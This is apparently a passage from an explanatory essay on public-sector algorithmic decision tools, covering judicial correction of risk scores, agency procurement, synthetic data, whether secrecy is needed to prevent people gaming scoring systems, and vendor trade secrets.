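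The essay also cites the chapter on how reasons help institutions evaluate and reform their rules. A judge who departs from a readable rule can explain which part was wrong so the agency can change it, while a judge who rejects an inscrutable score may only be able to say that it seemed too high.

Courts have still relied on judges to correct scores. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the risk score as long as it was not the deciding factor in the sentence. The court required a written warning about the tool's possible shortcomings and expected judges to disregard scores that conflicted with other evidence. But the vendor kept its method secret, so a judge could not tell how much the score already reflected that evidence.

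Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn policymakers against inserting a person into a process to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Laws on such systems rarely take into account that humans and machines work differently together than they do separately. For example, judges might accept scores when they are busy and reject them only for defendants they find sympathetic, which could produce worse decisions than either the judges or the tool would make alone.

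A more general argument is that human supervision cannot make up for an unfit tool. If a tool makes more mistakes than judges do without it, the county should stop using it, because judges who cannot see where it goes wrong cannot reliably correct it. If the tool makes fewer mistakes, judges who overrule it may add their own. So the county needs to find out how good the tool is before adopting it.

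A 1943 study by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin supports the second half of this argument. Sarbin compared how well a formula and counsellors predicted the grades of 162 first-year college students. The formula used only the students' high school rank and an aptitude test. The counsellors also had interviews and other tests, but the formula did slightly better. The counsellors gave too much weight to the two facts in the formula and made no systematic use of the rest.

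The argument is convincing for a bad tool but goes too far for a good one. A tool that predicts better than judges on average will still overestimate the danger from a defendant who broke both legs last week if none of its features covers injuries. A judge with the list of features can see that the score left out the injury, without understanding anything else about the model. Correcting the score for a fact it already includes, such as earlier arrests, is much harder.

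### Data scientists and subject experts

An inscrutable rule also causes trouble for the people who write it. In the pneumonia project, people needed medical knowledge to see why a real pattern in the data was dangerous. Strandburg warns that agencies may treat building a model as a technical job for the IT department, even though it involves policy choices such as what to predict. When an outside company builds the model, the user manual may be enough for people who operate the software, but not for people who have to design decision criteria together.

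Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, blame a "procurement mindset", in which agencies buy decision tools as if they were ordinary equipment. They cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problems the models were supposed to address. In the *Loomis* case, Wisconsin said that its risk tool compared each offender with others of the same gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that officials had discussed whether the tool should make that comparison.

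Ideally, Strandburg would have agencies develop their tools in-house, so that their data scientists could learn the subject over time, but she accepts that most agencies build tools too rarely for this to be practical. She more modestly proposes that large agencies employ a single data scientist to start and guide discussions with contractors. Small agencies have a harder problem. They may be the most attracted by the savings from automation but the least able to afford expertise, which makes finished products tempting.

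Ideally, each of the shared centres Strandburg suggests for small agencies would serve a single field, such as child welfare, which its staff would gradually learn about. She thinks such centres should receive public support if feasible, and that governments might even require agencies to take part. Advocacy groups could also set up centres, though perhaps not jointly with the agencies they criticise.

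Mulligan and Bamberger suggest a central body instead, modelled on the US Digital Service and 18F, two federal teams that helped agencies with technology. It could recruit specialists more easily than a small agency could, but its staff would know less about each agency's field. It would also depend on political support. In 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F and turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service.

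### Making up the missing data

Developers who have too few records of some kinds of people can create artificial ones, known as synthetic data. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2025), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, respond to an article by Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey, who classify these data by how much they depend on data collected from the real world. Cofone and colleagues think that the developers' assumptions about the world matter at least as much. They distinguish three types:

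- **Transformed data** are real records that developers have altered, for example by slightly changing patients' ages, usually to protect privacy or secrets. They keep some of the original statistics but also any gaps in the original sample.
- **Augmented data** combine real records with artificial ones, which developers add to make the whole collection more faithful to the world.
- **Simulated data** come almost entirely from background knowledge. They can be reliable with little or no collected data if developers know the underlying rules, such as those of a game or the laws of gravity.

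The paper uses Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool as an example. Altering the signs of gender in the old résumés could protect the applicants' privacy, but would not add any examples of successful women. Developers could add artificial résumés for such women, but they would have to assume what those résumés looked like, with few real ones to work from. Simulating applicants from scratch would require a theory of what makes a good employee, and no such theory is as reliable as the laws of gravity.

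Synthetic data can make a mistake look better supported. Suppose a developer who knew nothing about intensive care used the pneumonia records to generate 10,000 more asthma patients. The artificial patients would have the same low death rate as the real ones, and the model would rate asthma as safe based on what looked like much more evidence.

Cofone and colleagues want policymakers to examine whether the assumptions behind synthetic data are valid before encouraging, requiring or discouraging its use. Developers can write these assumptions down even when the finished model is inscrutable, so an agency could include them in the rulemaking record for doctors, lawyers and other experts to check.

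## Must decision tools be kept secret to stop people gaming them?

An agency that can explain most of its tool may still prefer not to. Officials and firms usually argue that people who know how a tool works will cheat it, or that the tool contains a vendor's trade secrets. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, scores tax returns to help choose which to audit, and keeps the formula and the scores secret so that tax evaders can't learn to avoid an audit. When the advocacy group Consumers Union tried to see the scoring models of several large insurers, the insurers successfully argued that the models were trade secrets and that confidentiality was in the public interest.

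Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that institutions exaggerate the danger of gaming. In a 2020 interview for NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, Strandburg said she and Cofone suspected that people sometimes used this danger as an excuse to avoid debating trade secrecy.

### What counts as gaming

People game a decision when they improve their chances of a good result without becoming any more qualified for it. Suppose a bail tool gives defendants a lower risk score if they have a job. A defendant who finds work may lower both his score and his real risk, but if a friend puts him on a payroll without giving him any work, only the score falls.

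Cofone and Strandburg's main example is a tool that estimates how likely police are to rearrest a prisoner released on parole. It relies on three proxies. Database entries stand in for facts about the prisoner, such as his work history. The estimate the tool calculates from this information stands in for his true chance of rearrest. Rearrest stands in for violent crime, which the parole board wants to prevent.

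The prisoner has no influence over the board's choice to predict rearrest, so he cannot exploit it. He could falsify the database entries, but few people can break into official records. His remaining option is to change his own behaviour, which Cofone and Strandburg consider the main realistic threat. They use three tests to decide whether disclosure would make this threat serious.

How easily people can game a tool depends partly on how closely the proxy tracks what the decision maker wants to know. If a software company chose applicants who subscribed to computer magazines, anyone could subscribe. If it used grades in software engineering courses, most applicants could only improve their grades by learning the subject. Even a close proxy can sometimes be gamed, however. A gang's meeting place may be an excellent clue to drug dealing until the gang learns that police are watching it.

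Gaming also depends on how easily people can alter the proxy. A short applicant for a job stacking shelves cannot grow taller after learning that the employer prefers tall people. Even when people can change something, they will do so only if the benefit is worth the cost. With a complex model, they may have to change many features together without knowing which combination would help. Cofone and Strandburg's conclusion lists cost as a separate condition, for a total of four.

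Cofone and Strandburg also ask whether the change leads to a mistaken decision. It does not if people become better qualified, or if they correct an error in the tool. They give the example of a defendant who is likely to be arrested for a minor drug offence but unlikely to hurt anyone. She lies about her addiction, the tool lowers her score, and she correctly goes free. The example is a weak argument for disclosure, because a violent defendant with an addiction could tell the same lie. It better supports predicting violent crime instead of arrests.

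### Credit scores, tax audits and police checkpoints

Disclosure does little harm in credit scoring. Someone who learns that lenders value prompt payment may start paying her debts on time, which makes her a better borrower. But some employers also use credit records to choose staff. Those records are a much looser proxy for job performance, so an applicant who improved her score might be no better at the job.

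Disclosure is harder to justify for tax audits. Suppose the IRS formula flagged anyone who claimed more than 10 percent of their income in charitable gifts. A cheat could easily claim 9.9 percent, avoid the flag and still underpay. The IRS therefore has a good reason to hide such thresholds. It has much less reason to hide what kind of underpayment the formula is meant to find, because taxpayers cannot change what the IRS chooses to look for.

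Secrecy is easiest to justify for the locations of drink-driving checkpoints. Checkpoints cover only a few roads, so a drunk driver who knows where they are can easily take another route and be just as dangerous. The police could still publish the locations afterwards, so people could see whether officers kept choosing the same neighbourhoods.

### What can an institution safely publish?

Cofone and Strandburg think institutions can usually disclose the outcome variable, the sources of the input data and any features that people cannot change. An institution can generally also show people their own data, which helps them find mistakes. If privacy prevents an institution from publishing the training data, it can at least say where the data came from.

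More controversially, they think an institution can often publish the full list of features if it withholds the weights. They point out that Canadian banks disclose how they assess mortgage risk. They say they see no gaming of these assessments, because applicants cannot easily change their income, employment or savings, but they cite no study that looked for it.

Hiding the weights also gives less protection than they suggest. People do not need to know how much a feature counts if they can guess which direction helps and can change it easily. They can also work together. A sequel, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), cites a 2021 study in which Mareike Möhlmann and colleagues described how Uber drivers used online forums to organise and game the company's system. Uber found some of the loopholes and kept changing the system to close them. Uber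 does not publish its algorithm, so the case shows that people can also game a secret tool, and that a company can respond by improving it.

Decision makers have reasons to overstate the danger of gaming. Disclosure might reveal bias or careless work, and they do not suffer all the harm from a wrong decision. An elected judge, for example, may worry more about the scandal if a released defendant commits a crime than about the harm of jailing someone unnecessarily. The tools that are easiest to game tend to use weak proxies, so an institution that hides a tool to prevent gaming may also be hiding how poor the tool is. Strandburg told NYU Law that there is often another option: "Construct a less gameable algorithm, and disclose." That costs money, though, and better data may not exist.

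### When gaming helps the decision maker

In *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016) model how people respond to a published algorithm and compare the designer's costs under transparent and secret algorithms. They assume that transparency is what allows users to act strategically, so they treat it as a disadvantage for the designer.

In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) model a firm that wants to hire talented people but cannot observe talent directly. The firm relies on two features instead. One is education, which makes people more productive and is easier for talented people to acquire. The other, such as wearing glasses, merely happens to be more common among talented people. Once the firm reveals that it uses this second feature, everyone copies it with almost no effort, and it no longer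 helps the firm identify talent.

Suppose 100 people, half of them talented, apply for jobs that pay 100 each. A talented worker produces work worth 160 and an untalented one produces nothing. A qualification costs 60 and adds 40 to the value of either worker's output. Forty of the talented applicants and 10 of the others wear glasses. If the firm secretly hires everyone with glasses, it gets 6,400 worth of work for 5,000 in wages, a profit of 1,400. Talented applicants already have an 80 percent chance of a job, so they won't pay 60 for a qualification that can raise their chances by only 20 points.

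If the firm publishes its method, all 100 applicants put on glasses and the firm has to rely on the qualification instead. Talented applicants will pay 60 for the qualification to get a job worth 100, but the others will not if it costs them 110. The firm hires 50 talented, qualified people, who together produce 10,000, and its profit rises to 5,000. But a talented applicant now gains only 40 after paying for the qualification, down from an average of 80, and the untalented lose their chance of a job.

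The result depends on how much the qualification costs each group. If it cost even talented applicants 120, nobody would get it. The average applicant would produce only 80, so the firm would hire nobody and lose its original profit of 1,400. If the qualification costs both groups similar amounts, both may get it, and the firm can still gain as long as getting it raises productivity enough. In some of these cases the applicants are better off too, but Wang and colleagues find that transparency usually helps one side and hurts the other.

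The model is a strong reply to employers who assume that gaming must hurt them, because it allows people to game one feature completely, without effort or expense. It is less relevant to bail. Once arrested, a defendant cannot change his age or earlier arrests, so the tool's loss of a useful clue would not push him to improve anything else. The model also leaves out the value of being able to challenge a decision, which is one of Strandburg's main reasons for disclosure.

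van den Boom (2026), in *The right to game AI-systems*, goes further and defends gaming as a way for people to contest systems they cannot otherwise challenge. She offers the right as a thought experiment and not as existing law. It would apply when a system scores people for an important decision and the claim of trade secrecy hides inequality instead of protecting innovation. Her example is an imaginary dashboard that tells drivers how their insurer scores them. It might show that hard braking counts for 35 percent of the score and driving late at night for 25 percent, and let them see how a change would affect their premium.

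Most of these drivers' changes would not be gaming in Cofone and Strandburg's sense, since people who drive less at night probably have fewer accidents. Van den Boom accepts that real abuse can happen. If people know that an insurer investigates only claims above a certain amount, they can inflate smaller claims to just below it. The insurer has good reason to keep that threshold secret, just as police do with the location of a checkpoint.

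### Vendors' trade secrets

Trade secret law protects valuable information that a firm keeps confidential. Its purpose is to let inventors earn back their costs before competitors copy their inventions. Rivals may invent the same thing independently or take a product apart to see how it works, so the protection often ends in practice.

When governments buy decision tools, this protection can extend to how they treat their own citizens. Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Access to Algorithms*, describes contracts with sweeping confidentiality terms, which governments cite when people ask how a system reached a decision. In their study of records requests, Brauneis and Goodman also named contractors' secrecy claims as a major obstacle, but agencies had often failed to insist on disclosure.

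Bloch-Wehba thinks scholars have neglected freedom of information laws. Anyone, including journalists, can use these laws, so the burden need not fall on poor people whose benefits a system has cut. But the federal law exempts trade secrets. People who sue over decisions about themselves have often obtained important information, because courts have repeatedly held that due process requires standards they can find out and challenge.

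A court can enforce that requirement without making the vendor reveal anything. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers complained that they could not check the secret scores their employer used to judge them. A federal judge let their due process claim go to trial, but said the proper remedy would be to stop the district from using the scores, not to publish the vendor's secrets. Under this approach, a vendor that keeps its secrets may lose its government customers.

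*The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* (Katyal, 2019) describes a more sweeping remedy, a 2017 New York City bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of their automated systems. Critics warned that this would create security risks, and the council set up a task force instead. Katyal argues that software firms rely on secrecy partly because copyright and patent protection is so uncertain.

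Some of these secrets may not qualify for protection. Katyal points out in another article, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that nobody can tell whether code is a genuine trade secret without examining it, but disclosing it could destroy the secret. Firms therefore tend to just assert that their code is a trade secret. When supposedly proprietary breathalyser code was revealed in one case, it consisted mostly of general algorithms. One solution is for experts to examine the code under a court's confidentiality order.

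Vendors have their strongest case for secrecy when they develop a product at their own expense and sell it to many customers. A company might spend years collecting data and testing a bail tool, and a competitor could then quickly copy the published model. If the company expected not to recover its costs, it might never build the tool, and small counties that cannot afford to develop their own would have nothing to buy.

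Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument for off-the-shelf products, but not for tools that governments build themselves or commission from scratch, because the public has already paid to develop those. They also think secrecy can last too long even for commercial products. Competitors can't easily reconstruct a decision tool, as they could a machine they bought and took apart, because its results are scattered among thousands of people. The original developer may also have data that nobody else can get.

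Their other objection is that buyers often cannot judge a decision tool's quality even after using it. If a county detains people because of a bad score, it never finds out how they would have behaved if released. A vendor might therefore make money from a poor tool, so secrecy would reward the wrong kind of innovation. Cofone and Strandburg suggest delayed or limited disclosure, which could give a vendor time to recover its costs.

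European law allows a similar compromise. According to *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of expert views on the GDPR, secrecy can justify giving people less information, but not so little that they lose their right to contest a decision.

### Where should the line be?

Strandburg's 2019 proposal for public rules already separates the text of a rule from its supporting record and from confidential material. The two arguments for secrecy affect each part differently:

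| Information | Strandburg's proposal | Could people use it to game? | Could a rival profit from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision criteria and outcome variable | Publish in the rule | Rarely | Rarely |
| Features | Publish in the rule | Yes, if people can change them cheaply | Yes, if the vendor found unusual ones |
| Combination scheme | Publish in the rule | Only if people know how to change their score | Rarely |
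| Summary and sources of training data, test methods and results | Put in the rulemaking record | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Individual training files | Normally keep confidential for privacy | Rarely | Yes |
| Some technical parameters | May stay confidential | Sometimes | Yes |

The features cause the most difficulty, because a vendor may have spent a lot of money discovering which ones work and because they are what people would try to change. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that an institution could let only an auditor or oversight body see the parts that people might game. But then the public could not comment on those features or object that one was irrelevant or unfair. For a bail tool, this would be a lot to give up, because most of the likely features are hard to change and easy to guess.

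Their 2026 article adds a way to decide when to demand more information. Institutions would first publish how often a tool makes each type of mistake and how the mistakes vary between groups. These figures don't reveal how to game or copy the tool. If the tool made far more mistakes about one group, or far more of one type, the law would presume that the institution should disclose more, unless it could justify the pattern.

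Outsiders have found such patterns without seeing the formula. Katyal recounts that the news organisation ProPublica compared the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what happened to them later. The tool wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white defendants.

A county would probably count its tool's mistakes by comparing predictions with arrests, so it would have to publish the outcome variable along with the error rates.
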